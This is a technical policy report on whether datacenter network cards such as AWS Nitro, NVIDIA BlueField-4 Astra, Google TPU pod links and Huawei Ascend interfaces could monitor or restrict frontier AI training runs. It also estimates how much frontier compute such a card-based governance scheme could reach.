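Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) is a network device that customers can attach to an EC2 server to speed up AI and scientific computing, according to AWS's *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2*. EFA is a function of the Nitro hardware rather than a separate card. It uses Scalable Reliable Datagram (SRD), Amazon's own network protocol. Amazon built SRD into its third-generation Nitro chip, according to slides from an OpenFabrics Alliance (2019) workshop.

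On Amazon's GB200 servers, a gradient goes from the GPU's memory to the Nitro card without passing through the host's operating system, as AWS's *New Amazon EC2 P6e-GB200 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs* explains. The card sends the packets over several network paths using SRD, which resends lost packets but doesn't keep them in order. Another Nitro card receives them and delivers the data to the destination GPU. This is much the same route as in a cluster with ConnectX cards, except that the cards at both ends are computers Amazon controls.

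Front-end traffic uses separate connections on the same system. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances* lists 6.4 terabits per second of EFA capacity for a server with eight B300 GPUs, and another 300 gigabits per second for ordinary networking. Gradients that a developer diverted to the front-end network would still go through a Nitro card, so Amazon could apply the same limit to both routes.

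### Amazon's cards in NVIDIA's racks

Amazon replaces NVIDIA's network cards with Nitro cards in its version of the GB200 rack, which it calls an UltraServer. It began renting these out in July 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon P6e-GB200 UltraServers now available for the highest GPU performance in EC2* (2025). Each rack has 28.8 terabits per second of EFA capacity for its 72 GPUs, or 400 gigabits per second per GPU. NVIDIA's design has the same capacity, so on paper the replacement does not slow the back-end network.

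This is a useful precedent for a governance scheme that would put a different network card into NVIDIA's racks. Most companies would find it hard to follow, because Amazon already had its own chip, network protocol and drivers from several earlier generations.

Amazon stayed with its own Nitro cards for the Vera Rubin generation rather than going back to NVIDIA's. Vera Rubin servers became generally available on EC2 on December 1, 2026, according to NVIDIA's announcement, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026). AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said the same day that the new UltraServers use EFA from the seventh-generation Nitro card (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). That card supports up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as its predecessor.

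| Amazon system | Accelerators | Total EFA capacity | EFA capacity per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 UltraServer | 64 | 12.8 Tb/s | 200 Gb/s |
| Trainium3 UltraServer | Up to 144 | Not published | Not published |
| GB200 UltraServer | 72 | 28.8 Tb/s | 400 Gb/s |
| GB300 UltraServer | 72 | Not listed separately | Not listed separately |
| B300 server | 8 | 6.4 Tb/s | 800 Gb/s |
| Vera Rubin UltraServer | 72 | 115.2 Tb/s | 1,600 Gb/s |

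Trainium is Amazon's own line of accelerators. The Trainium2 total comes from Converge Digest's report of an AWS talk, and the Vera Rubin total comes from AiSeek's *AWS makes Vera Rubin UltraServers generally available* (2026), an automated summary of AWS's announcement. The Vera Rubin total is plausible because it equals the bandwidth of one seventh-generation card per GPU.

There is no sign that NVIDIA network cards carry back-end traffic in any of these systems. The evidence is strong for the NVIDIA-based servers, because AWS or its chief executive says that they use EFA, but less direct for Trainium3. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers* describes the links inside the UltraServer but does not mention EFA. However, AWS's *Nitro system considerations for performance tuning* (2025) says that all current EC2 server types process network packets on Nitro cards, and Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils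 Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, reports that every EC2 server still runs on Nitro. Amazon also plans to use EFA with Trainium4, due in 2027. Trainium3 therefore probably uses EFA too.

NVIDIA builds ConnectX-8 chips into its standard board for eight B300 GPUs, so Amazon's B300 servers presumably either use a modified board or leave the chips' network ports idle. In both cases the gradients would go through Nitro.

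It is less certain which cards Amazon's future servers will have. Buck reports plans to install 2 million more NVIDIA GPUs at AWS in 2027 and 2028, and says the companies are deepening their collaboration in areas that include networking. That could mean anything from shared software to NVIDIA cards in some of the servers. Amazon's record suggests that most of these GPUs will have Nitro cards, but an estimate should treat this as a forecast.

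### Project Rainier

Amazon's best-known training cluster is Project Rainier, which it built with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Amazon says the two companies connected more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips, making Rainier five times as large as the infrastructure behind Anthropic's previous generation of models. Amazon has since designed clusters for up to a million Trainium chips, though this is a maximum, not a count of installed chips.

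Within an UltraServer, the chips communicate over direct links that bypass the Nitro cards. Traffic between UltraServers uses EFA. If Rainier's servers have the standard 200 gigabits per second for each chip, their total back-end capacity is

500,000 × 200 gigabits per second = 100 petabits per second.

Copying even 1% of that to a central facility for checking would mean sending 125 terabytes per second when the network was busy. A scheme that sampled Rainier's traffic would have to do most of the checking on the cards and send out only the results.

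Rainier has five times as many accelerators as the first phase of xAI's Colossus, although each Trainium2 is less powerful than a Hopper GPU. The more important difference is that Rainier's Nitro cards must be running, because Amazon's servers can't start without them, whereas xAI has probably left the processors on its back-end cards switched off.

Anthropic is Amazon's customer and doesn't administer the cards, so its engineers would have no obvious way to remove a limit that Amazon had set for a regulator. But Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and earns revenue from its training, so it wouldn't be a neutral enforcer.

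### Zero operator access

AWS promises its customers that nobody, including its own employees, can access their data on Nitro servers. The keys that encrypt network and storage traffic exist unencrypted only in the protected memory of the Nitro cards. According to AWS, neither its operators nor the customer's software can read the keys. AiSeek reports that the Vera Rubin servers encrypt EFA traffic by default.

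The Nitro card's encryption would make network taps much less useful at Amazon. A tap between two servers would record encrypted packets, and no employee could hand over the keys. The card handles the data before encryption, so a check on the contents would have to run inside it unless Amazon changed how it manages the keys.

Amazon could add such a check remotely, because it already installs signed firmware on Nitro cards while customers' programs are running, with almost no noticeable interruption. Its promise limits what its employees can see, but not what functions the company can add to future firmware. A check that examined samples inside the card and released only a signed result would be easier to reconcile with that promise than one that sent copies of the data to a regulator, though some customers might still see any such check as a breach.

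Nitro passes the first three tests for an installed card. The fourth test is whether someone can reprogram it. Only Amazon can write the new function for Nitro, because AWS offers no tools for programming the card, whereas NVIDIA publishes them for BlueField.

It is also unclear how much EFA traffic a Nitro card's processor could read. The cards encrypt data with dedicated circuits, which can run at full speed without the processor touching each packet. At 1.6 terabits per second, a 1% sample would be 2 gigabytes per second in each direction. AWS has not published enough about the chip to show whether the processor could handle that on top of its normal work. It is safer to assume that Nitro could enforce rules about which servers may communicate, because it already isolates customers' networks.

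### How BlueField Astra works

NVIDIA designed Astra for cloud companies that rent out Vera Rubin racks as bare metal. In earlier designs, software on the host configured the back-end cards, so a customer who controlled the host might change the settings and reach another customer's servers. Astra moves this configuration to the BlueField-4.

Suppose a regulator has approved 100 servers for a training run, and the cloud company wants to stop them from exchanging gradients with any other servers. Based on NVIDIA's description of Astra, the company could do this in four steps.

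1. The cloud company sends its list of approved servers to the BlueField-4 in each server, through a management port that the host doesn't control.
2. Software on the BlueField-4's Arm cores turns the list into settings for the back-end cards. NVIDIA supplies a version of Open vSwitch, a common program for managing virtual networks, for this purpose.
3. The BlueField-4 writes the settings to the server's ConnectX-9 cards. It has a dedicated connection to each of them, so the commands don't pass through the host's processor.
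4. The ConnectX-9 hardware checks packets against the settings. If a GPU tries to send a gradient to a server that isn't on the list, the card blocks it.

The customer's software can still use the ConnectX-9 cards to send and receive data, but it has no access to their management functions, so it can't change the list or see how the cloud company has configured the network. NVIDIA also says that keeping the policies on the DPU gives cloud companies clearer audit trails, which a regulator could use to check when a rule changed.

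Astra protects the settings from the customer, but not from whoever administers the BlueField-4.

### NVIDIA's earlier generations

NVIDIA says that Astra lets the DPU control all network traffic into and out of a server for the first time. This implies that the DPUs in its standard GB200 and GB300 trays did not control the back-end network, which is consistent with the parts lists for those trays. By NVIDIA's account, it would therefore be wrong to count every GB300 with a BlueField-3 as a server whose DPU controls its gradient traffic.

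New software alone probably couldn't give the older racks the same protection. Astra relies on the dedicated connections between the DPU and the ConnectX-9 cards, which NVIDIA built into the Vera Rubin tray. A program on a GB300's BlueField-3 could send the host a request to configure the ConnectX-8 cards, but the host could ignore the request or later reverse the changes.

The claim to be first is fair for NVIDIA's standard trays but too broad for the industry. Amazon's GB200 racks had Nitro cards on both networks in July 2025, well before the first Vera Rubin racks. An operator with BlueField-3 SuperNICs could also have controlled the back-end network from the cards' Arm cores. The phrase "all network traffic" does not include NVLink.

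### Controlling the settings and reading the data

Under Astra, the BlueField-4 controls the back-end cards, but gradients go from the GPU through a ConnectX-9 to the switch without passing through the DPU's processor. Sending all of this traffic through the DPU would be impractical. NVIDIA advertises 1.6 terabits per second for each GPU's ConnectX-9 connection, so a tray with four GPUs would have 6.4 terabits per second, eight times the speed of the BlueField-4's own network connection.

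Control over the settings is enough to enforce rules about which servers may communicate. It would also cut off an unlicensed customer more effectively than blocking the front-end network alone, because it could stop a training run already under way.

Astra might also help with the encryption in Petrie and Aarne's scheme. If the BlueField-4, rather than the host's software, supplied the keys, the customer could not pass them to an unapproved server. NVIDIA has not described Astra managing keys this way, but doing so would be a natural extension of its control over the card's other settings.

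Measuring the amount of training is much harder. The DPU can monitor the ConnectX-9 cards, so it could perhaps report how much data each server had sent. But the volume of gradients depends mainly on the size of the model, and not on how much computation the GPUs did before exchanging them. Consider a model with 100 billion parameters and two bytes for each number in the gradient. The gradient is 200 gigabytes whether a copy of the model has processed 1 million tokens since the last exchange or 4 million. At six operations per parameter per token, the computation is

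6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations

in the first case and four times as much in the second. A traffic counter would show the same 200 gigabytes for both.

To tell these cases apart, a scheme would need information from inside the server, such as the interlock logs that Petrie and Aarne propose. Samples of the data could help check a developer's declaration, and the ConnectX-9 might in principle copy a small fraction of its packets to the DPU. A 1% sample of the tray's maximum traffic would be 8 gigabytes per second in each direction. NVIDIA has not announced a function for this, and its description of Astra covers settings, monitoring and enforcement but not reading the contents of back-end traffic.

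Nitro has an advantage because the card that Amazon controls also carries the gradients, so Amazon could in principle inspect them. Amazon would have to write the program to do this, and the processor might be too slow.

| Governance task | Nitro with EFA | BlueField-4 with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the customer from changing the network settings | Yes | Yes |
| Block gradients between certain servers | Yes, if Amazon adds the rule | Yes, if the cloud company adds the rule |
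| Count the data that each server sends | Probably | Probably |
| Read samples of the gradients | Possible in principle; speed unknown | Only if the ConnectX-9 can copy packets to the DPU |
| Recompute part of a GPU's work | No evidence | No evidence |

### Who has deployed Astra

CoreWeave is the most likely user. In June 2026 it became the first cloud company to bring up a Vera Rubin NVL72, and it lists both ConnectX-9 SuperNICs and BlueField-4 DPUs among the rack's components. Its first Vera Rubin customer was Cognition, which makes an AI agent for software engineering. Patrizio (2026) reports in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that Cognition had its cluster running in early September.

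CoreWeave says it uses BlueField-4 to isolate customers from one another and to take over infrastructure work, while customers run their programs across the whole rack. Astra is meant for this, but CoreWeave's BlueField-3 DPUs already isolated customers on the front-end network without Astra. The statement therefore confirms that CoreWeave uses BlueField-4, but not that it has turned on control of the back-end network.

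An operator can have a Vera Rubin rack without having Astra. According to NVIDIA's BlueField-4 datasheet, Astra is available only on "select" Rubin platforms with ConnectX-9 cards. The operator also has to install a BlueField-4, and Chu and colleagues expect most hyperscalers to choose something else.

Google's A5X servers are bare-metal Vera Rubin machines with ConnectX-9 cards, but Google's own Titanium IPU serves the front-end network. Google therefore has to solve the same problem as Astra without the BlueField-4 DPU that Astra runs on. It may have built its own connection between the Titanium card and the ConnectX-9s, or it may isolate customers in the network switches. Neither Google nor NVIDIA has said which.

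| Operator | Vera Rubin status by early December 2026 | Card with its own processor | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Available to customers | BlueField-4, confirmed | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| Amazon | Available to customers | Nitro, seventh generation | No; Amazon uses its own design |
| Google | In use by at least one customer | Titanium IPU | Unlikely |
| Microsoft | Racks running | Probably Azure Boost | Unlikely |
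| Oracle | Racks running | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nebius | First racks installed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nscale | First servers running | Unknown | Unknown |

Nscale is a British company that rents out GPUs. Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system* reports that Nscale's servers come from Dell but does not name their network cards. Nscale and Nebius are the kind of smaller cloud that Chu and colleagues expect to buy BlueField-4, so either could turn out to use Astra.

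Lists of companies that have adopted DOCA, NVIDIA's DPU software, are poor evidence of this. When NVIDIA launched BlueField-4, Converge Digest reported that CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Oracle, xAI and others were adopting DOCA. But DOCA also runs on the BlueField-3, and a company can use it to manage storage or front-end traffic without giving the DPU control of the cards that carry gradients.

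## Training traffic that no network card carries

Even if every server had a Nitro card or a DPU running Astra, much of the communication in a training run would bypass the cards because it stays on the scale-up network. How much traffic a governance scheme would miss depends partly on how the developer divides the model, but mostly on how many accelerators the scale-up network connects. That network connects 72 accelerators in an NVIDIA rack and more than 9,000 in one of Google's pods.

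### Bandwidth inside and outside the rack

For Amazon's GB200 racks, AWS publishes both figures. The 72 GPUs have 130 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth in total and 28.8 terabits per second of EFA bandwidth through the Nitro cards. The NVLink figure is in bytes and adds both directions together, while network card speeds are normally in bits and for one direction. In one direction, each GPU's share of NVLink is therefore

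130 terabytes per second × 8 ÷ 72 ÷ 2 ≈ 7.2 terabits per second.

Its share of EFA bandwidth is 0.4 terabits per second, so the ratio is 18 to 1. The ratio is 9 to 1 in OpenAI's GB200 clusters, because their ConnectX-8 cards are twice as fast.

The gap is wider on Amazon's own accelerators. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that each Trainium3 chip can send 1.2 terabytes per second over its scale-up links, but that most racks will have only 200 gigabits per second of EFA bandwidth per chip, a ratio of 48 to 1. AWS gives the scale-up bandwidth as 2 terabytes per second, which would make the ratio 40 to 1 if that figure counts both directions. The article also describes the Nitro cards that provide EFA in each Trainium3 tray, which is more direct evidence that these servers use EFA than Amazon's general statements about its cloud.

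Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, has the same ratio of scale-up to data center network bandwidth as most Trainium3 racks. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 1,200 gigabytes per second of bidirectional bandwidth over the Inter-Chip Interconnect (ICI), Google's scale-up network, and 100 gigabits per second per chip over the data center network. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that Google doubled the ICI bandwidth for the newer TPU 8t and raised the data center bandwidth by up to four times.

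| System | Scale-up, per accelerator | Through network cards, per accelerator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 with ConnectX-8 (OpenAI) | 7.2 Tb/s | 0.8 Tb/s | 9 to 1 |
| GB200 with Nitro (Amazon) | 7.2 Tb/s | 0.4 Tb/s | 18 to 1 |
| Google TPU 8t | 9.6 Tb/s | Up to 0.4 Tb/s | At least 24 to 1 |
| Trainium3, most racks | 9.6 Tb/s | 0.2 Tb/s | 48 to 1 |
| Google Ironwood | 4.8 Tb/s | 0.1 Tb/s | 48 to 1 |

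These are all maximum rates in one direction, assuming Google quotes its data center bandwidth that way. An 18 to 1 ratio in capacity does not mean that the cards carry one-nineteenth of a training run's traffic, because one network can be idle while the other is busy.

### Which forms of parallelism cross between servers

The traffic depends on how the developer divides the work. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes four common methods, and large runs usually combine several of them.

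| Method | What the accelerators exchange | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results of a single layer | Scale-up network |
| Expert parallelism | Tokens sent to specialized parts of the model and back | Scale-up network if the group fits, otherwise back-end |
| Pipeline parallelism | The output of one group of layers, sent to the next | Often back-end |
| Data parallelism | Gradients | Scale-up network first, then back-end |

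Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer, so the accelerators have to combine their results several times per layer before they can continue. In an example from Xu and colleagues, eight GPUs process 8,192 tokens together with Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and each GPU has to send about 470 megabytes per exchange. A network card running at 400 gigabits per second would need about 9 milliseconds to send that, while NVLink on a GB200 needs about half a millisecond. Since a training step involves hundreds of these exchanges, developers keep tensor parallelism on the scale-up network.

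Expert parallelism splits a model's many specialized subnetworks, called experts, across GPUs. The model sends each token to only a few experts, which may be on different servers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model with the experts spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers, and much of the token traffic had to go through network cards. A group of 64 GPUs would fit in one GB200 rack, where this traffic could stay on NVLink. Moving a run to newer hardware can therefore reduce the data passing through network cards even if the developer doesn't change the model.

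Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different groups of accelerators, and data parallelism gives each group its own copy of the model. Both tolerate a slower network better than tensor parallelism does. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes very large jobs that run tensor parallelism on the fastest links and data parallelism on the outermost network, which sometimes runs between buildings.

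To save bandwidth, the GPUs in a rack can add their gradients together over NVLink, exchange only the sums with other racks, and then distribute the result. A check on the back-end card could compare these sums with what the developer declared, but it couldn't separate one GPU's contribution from another's.

### How much of the traffic reaches the cards

Published estimates of the cards' share for large models range from a few percent to 70%. Jia, Das and colleagues (2026), in *NIXT*, measured this share on 2,048 H100s training NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B. Network cards carried 70.4% of the bytes in the GPUs' group exchanges, and nearly all the rest stayed on NVLink. At the low end, *UB-Mesh* (2025), which presents a Huawei network design, attributes about 97% of training traffic to tensor parallelism and a related method for splitting long texts. The design keeps the traffic from both methods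 local. *On the Impact of Intra-node Communication* (2025) models five traffic patterns, in which between zero and 20% of traffic crosses between servers. The pattern with zero is for a model small enough to fit on one accelerator.

The measurement is the best evidence about an actual training run, but it was taken on servers with only eight GPUs each, so a rack of 72 could keep more traffic inside the rack. The other figures come from models of training and depend on those models' assumptions.

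One reason for the wide range is that the two main kinds of traffic grow with different things. Tensor-parallel traffic grows with the number of tokens, while gradient traffic depends on the number of parameters and how often the copies of the model synchronize. Meta split each copy of Llama 3.1 405B over 128 GPUs, so each GPU held about 3.2 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient value, and with a common method that sends the data about twice, each GPU sends

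3.2 billion × 2 bytes × 2 ≈ 13 gigabytes

per synchronization. Suppose tensor parallelism needs four exchanges per layer and each GPU works on eight layers. For each sequence of 8,192 tokens, the GPU then also sends

0.47 gigabytes × 4 × 8 ≈ 15 gigabytes

over NVLink. If the copies synchronize after every sequence, gradients make up about 46% of this traffic. If they synchronize after 16 sequences, the share falls to about 5%. The example leaves out pipeline traffic, but it shows that a developer can greatly change the cards' share without touching the hardware.

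Developers also have ordinary reasons to reduce network traffic. Patel and colleagues report that Amazon expects skilled customers such as Anthropic to send less data over the network by using pipeline parallelism, which is partly why 200 gigabits per second per chip is enough for most Trainium3 racks.

### Google's TPU pods

Google's pods are the hardest for a scheme based on network cards to cover. An Ironwood pod joins 9,216 chips through ICI, and a TPU 8t superpod joins 9,600. The other eighth-generation chip, the TPU 8i, is mainly for running trained models, and its pods have up to 1,152 chips.

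*TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025) describes how Google builds an Ironwood pod. Each rack holds 64 chips in a 4×4×4 cube. Copper cables and circuit boards connect the chips inside the cube, and 96 optical fibers leave through its six faces. Optical circuit switches connect 144 of these racks. Each chip links directly to its neighbors in three dimensions, so data for a distant chip passes through other chips.

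This route has no network card, and the optical switches can't substitute for one because they redirect light between fibers without reading the packets. A governance function inside the pod would have to run on the TPUs or use taps on the links.

Three kinds of traffic still enter or leave the pod through network cards: training data, storage traffic such as checkpoints, and traffic from computation shared with other pods. For the TPU 8t, Google divides these between two networks. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes the Virgo network as connecting pods to each other and the older Jupiter network as connecting them to storage and ordinary servers. Jupiter also links separate sites for very large training runs, so some gradients would cross Jupiter even though it is otherwise the front-end network.

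The TPU 8t's network cards can read the chip's memory without going through the host, much as network cards do in GPU clusters. A card on Virgo would therefore be a suitable place to check traffic between pods. Google does not name the card in these descriptions, and the evidence about the front-end cards in its TPU servers is also weak.

A training run has to extend beyond one pod when that pod can't finish it in time. Xu and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days, with chips running at 40% of their peak speed, would take about 18,500 H100s or about 7,900 Ironwood chips. The H100 figure is close to the more than 16,000 that Meta reported using. A single Ironwood pod is large enough to hold that many Ironwood chips, so Google could train a model of this size without sending any gradients through a network card.

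The largest runs now need more than one pod. The first phase of Colossus had 100,000 Hopper GPUs, and matching its computing power would take about five Ironwood pods or four TPU 8t pods. Google's Virgo network can link 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or about 14 pods, and Gupta and Mugazambi say that Google's software can combine more than a million chips in one training cluster. These figures are capacities, not reports of actual runs, but Google would have little reason to build so much capacity if its largest models fitted in a pod.

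A developer could also keep a training run inside one pod by training for longer. If a TPU 8t is half as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 4-bit, a full superpod running at 40% of peak could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year of 8-bit training, 20 times the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Competition makes a year-long run unattractive, but a developer trying to evade a limit might accept the delay.

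Cankaya and colleagues propose gateways that record only what enters and leaves the data center, so Google's pods do not prevent their use. The researchers think the design could scale to clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators using hardware already on the market.

### Huawei's Ascend systems

Huawei puts the connection to the back-end network on the accelerator itself. Its CloudMatrix384 system joins 384 Ascend accelerators and 192 ordinary processors across 16 racks. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that each accelerator consists of two dies, or pieces of silicon. Each die has seven transceivers for Unified Bus, Huawei's scale-up network, and a separate interface for the RDMA network that connects one CloudMatrix384 to another.

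Gradients can therefore travel between systems without crossing a network card that a third party could replace. A check on this traffic would have to run on the accelerator, in the switches or on a tap.

Huawei's DPU, called Qingtian, serves the front-end network. Each server of eight accelerators has one, attached to one of the four host processors. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) lists several network cards per server, so the Qingtian may not be the only one.

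The Qingtian card also runs a program called MatrixLink, which configures links on both the Unified Bus and RDMA networks. As with Astra, the DPU controls a network whose data it doesn't carry. The card might therefore pass the back-end test, although it is unclear whether host software could override its settings. Huawei would have to add any governance rule itself. That could work for a Chinese regulator but would give a foreign government little assurance.

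Zuo and colleagues suggest that future designs merge the RDMA network into the front-end, because the heaviest traffic stays inside each system and the front-end could handle the gradients. If Huawei did this and kept the Qingtian card, the card might carry gradients. But Huawei is also integrating the network more closely with its chips. *OpenURMA* (2026), which describes an open implementation of Unified Bus, says the protocol is designed to let the network hardware sit beside the processor instead of on a separate peripheral. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 uses Unified Bus, but its hardware design is closed, so outsiders would find it hard to check or modify.

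The Ascend 950 also comes in much larger systems. In his keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Eric Xu (2025) announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 8,192 accelerators, for the fourth quarter of 2026. Huawei showed it at a Shanghai conference in July, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). Xu also said that Huawei had deployed more than 300 of the 384-chip systems, or over 115,000 accelerators.

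The Atlas 950 has nearly as many accelerators as an Ironwood pod but less than a fifth of the computing power, because each chip is slower. Training runs on Huawei's hardware would therefore need several pods, and the network between them, at a much smaller scale than runs on Google's.

### Judging the size of a run from the back-end

Supporters of card-based schemes can reply that a card doesn't need to carry most of a large run's data to reveal it. A frontier run on GPUs has to spread over many racks, which have to exchange gradients over the back-end network.

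Estimates by Xu and colleagues support this. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B and the other data needed to update them would fit on about 45 B200 GPUs, fewer than the 72 in a GB200 rack. But training the model in 60 days would take about 8,100 B200s, enough to fill 113 racks. Training it on one rack would take more than 18 years.

The cards could record which racks exchange gradients and for how long. This would give an upper limit on the computation, since a rack can't exceed its peak speed. Suppose 100 GB200 racks communicate regularly for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. Each rack's peak in 8-bit arithmetic is 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so together they could perform at most

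100 × (3.6 × 10¹⁷) × (5.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

At 40% of peak, the true figure would be about 7 × 10²⁵. This method counts racks and days instead of the volume of gradients, which is a poor measure of computation. It also needs much less from the card than an interlock does, because the card only has to keep a trustworthy record of its connections.

The method can't measure anything smaller than one scale-up system. The table gives each system's size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit speed. The CloudMatrix384 figure is based on 16-bit speeds instead, and the TPU 8t figure assumes that its 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed.

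| Scale-up system | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack | 72 | 180 |
| Trainium3 UltraServer | 144 | 180 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 300 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 4,000 |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 21,500 |
| Google TPU 8t superpod | 9,600 | 31,000 |

A unit of 180 H100s is small enough to give a useful estimate of a large run on a cluster of GB200 racks. At Google, however, a run equivalent to 20,000 H100s might produce no traffic between pods. A regulator could still assume that every pod was training at full speed, but that would greatly overstate the amount of training at a company that also uses its pods to serve customers.

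Scher and Thiergart are skeptical about using the number of chips to identify training under an international agreement. Large training runs stand out because they use thousands of chips for many days, but a state that controls the whole data center could disguise one as many smaller jobs. This would be harder if the cards recorded every connection, because the smaller jobs would have to exchange results to produce a single model. But the exchanges could be rare and could go over the front-end network or through shared storage, so the scheme would have to monitor those routes too.

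Heavy back-end traffic also doesn't prove that a cluster is training, because inference can produce it too. In CloudMatrix384, the accelerators that process a user's prompt send their intermediate results over the RDMA network to others that generate the answer. But separate copies of a finished model normally don't need to synchronize, so a hundred racks exchanging data at the same regular intervals would be a reason for an inspection.

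Missing cards would affect connection records less than interlock logs. If a rack with a suitable card exchanges data with a rack that has none, the first rack's card can still record the connection. Only traffic between two racks without suitable cards would go unrecorded.

Larger scale-up systems will make all of these estimates coarser. NVIDIA has announced a Vera Rubin Ultra system that connects 576 GPUs through NVLink, eight times as many as in its current racks. UALink, an open alternative to NVLink, can connect up to 1,024 accelerators, and China Daily reports that almost every major computing vendor at the Shanghai conference showed a similar system. A training run that has to span several racks today might fit inside a single system in a few years.

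## The share of frontier compute a DPU-based scheme could reach

At the end of 2025, the five largest US developers of frontier AI had the computing power of about 6.1 million H100s. Probably between 7% and 25% of it, and most likely about 13%, used back-end network cards with their own processors. The estimate falls to about 10% if it includes only cards whose software the host cannot alter, and nearly all of that is in Amazon's data centers. The range is wide mainly because companies rarely say which network cards they use. Uncertainty about how much compute each developer has affects the result less.

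### How much compute each developer uses

The best public estimates come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI chips and data centers. The figures are in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
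| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100% |

These figures include compute for research, training and serving users, so they are much larger than the compute used in any single training run. They also count chips that a developer has available but leaves idle.

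The evidence is better for some developers than for others. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts to H100-equivalents using the mix of chips NVIDIA was selling. The estimate for Anthropic starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure from a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, sent to investors. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI had to estimate how much of the parent company's compute goes to the AI lab. DeepMind's share of Google's running chips could be from 32% to 67%. SpaceXAI's estimate is the firmest because the company has published chip counts. The documentation gives its median as 635,000 instead of 615,000, but using the higher figure would raise SpaceXAI's share of the total by only 0.3 percentage points.

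The low ends of the five intervals sum to 4.3 million and the high ends to 8.8 million. The true total is probably well inside that range, since all five estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction.

OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models. Including them could raise the figure by up to 25%. Anthropic's figure includes the equivalent chips at its cloud providers because Anthropic pays for them. Counting Microsoft's chips would lower the highest estimate of back-end coverage from 25% to 23%.

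### Where each developer's compute runs

The low estimate counts a card only if a company or a close observer has confirmed it. The high estimate adds cards for which there is some evidence, and assumes their owners have chosen settings that would suit a governance scheme.

OpenAI rents almost all of its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. No breakdown among the three has been published. CoreWeave's part matters for the low estimate because only CoreWeave reports a full DPU in every server. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave was running 781,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. CoreWeave's second-largest customer, almost certainly OpenAI, provided 20% of its revenue in early 2026. If OpenAI used the same share of the chips, it had about 156,000 H100-equivalents at CoreWeave. The high estimate assumes that Microsoft's and Oracle's servers also have front-end DPUs. Neither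 estimate includes back-end coverage for OpenAI, because its known large clusters use ConnectX cards.

Anthropic's compute in 2025 came mostly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips drew 52% of the power, with a range of 35% to 70%. Trainium2 delivers about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 977 for the rest of Anthropic's chips, so its share of the computing power is lower:

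(0.52 × 754) ÷ (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 46%.

The range of 35% to 70% becomes 29% to 64% in the same way. The low estimate assumes that Trainium2 is 29% of Anthropic's compute and the rest is at Google. The high estimate puts 80% at Amazon, with 64% on Trainium2 and 16% on NVIDIA GPUs, which also have Nitro cards there. The 16% is an assumption, because Anthropic rents NVIDIA chips from both companies and nobody has published the split.

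TPUs provide about three quarters of Google's computing power, and NVIDIA GPUs provide the rest. DeepMind mainly uses TPUs, so both estimates treat all of its compute as TPUs. The only source for Titanium offload cards in TPU servers is one secondary report, so the low estimate counts none of DeepMind's compute as having a card and the high estimate counts all of it. Neither estimate includes a card on the network between pods, because Google has not named one.

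Meta's front-end card is unknown, so Meta's compute also counts as zero in the low estimate and in full in the high one. No source reports a card with a full processor on Meta's back-end network.

SpaceXAI had 200,000 Hopper GPUs and 140,000 GB200s in its two Colossus data centers, or about 554,000 H100-equivalents. It probably rented the rest of its compute elsewhere. The low estimate counts only the first 100,000 Hopper GPUs, which NVIDIA has confirmed use BlueField-3 SuperNICs. The high estimate assumes that both data centers used these SuperNICs throughout, and that the cards' Arm cores were on and locked against the host.

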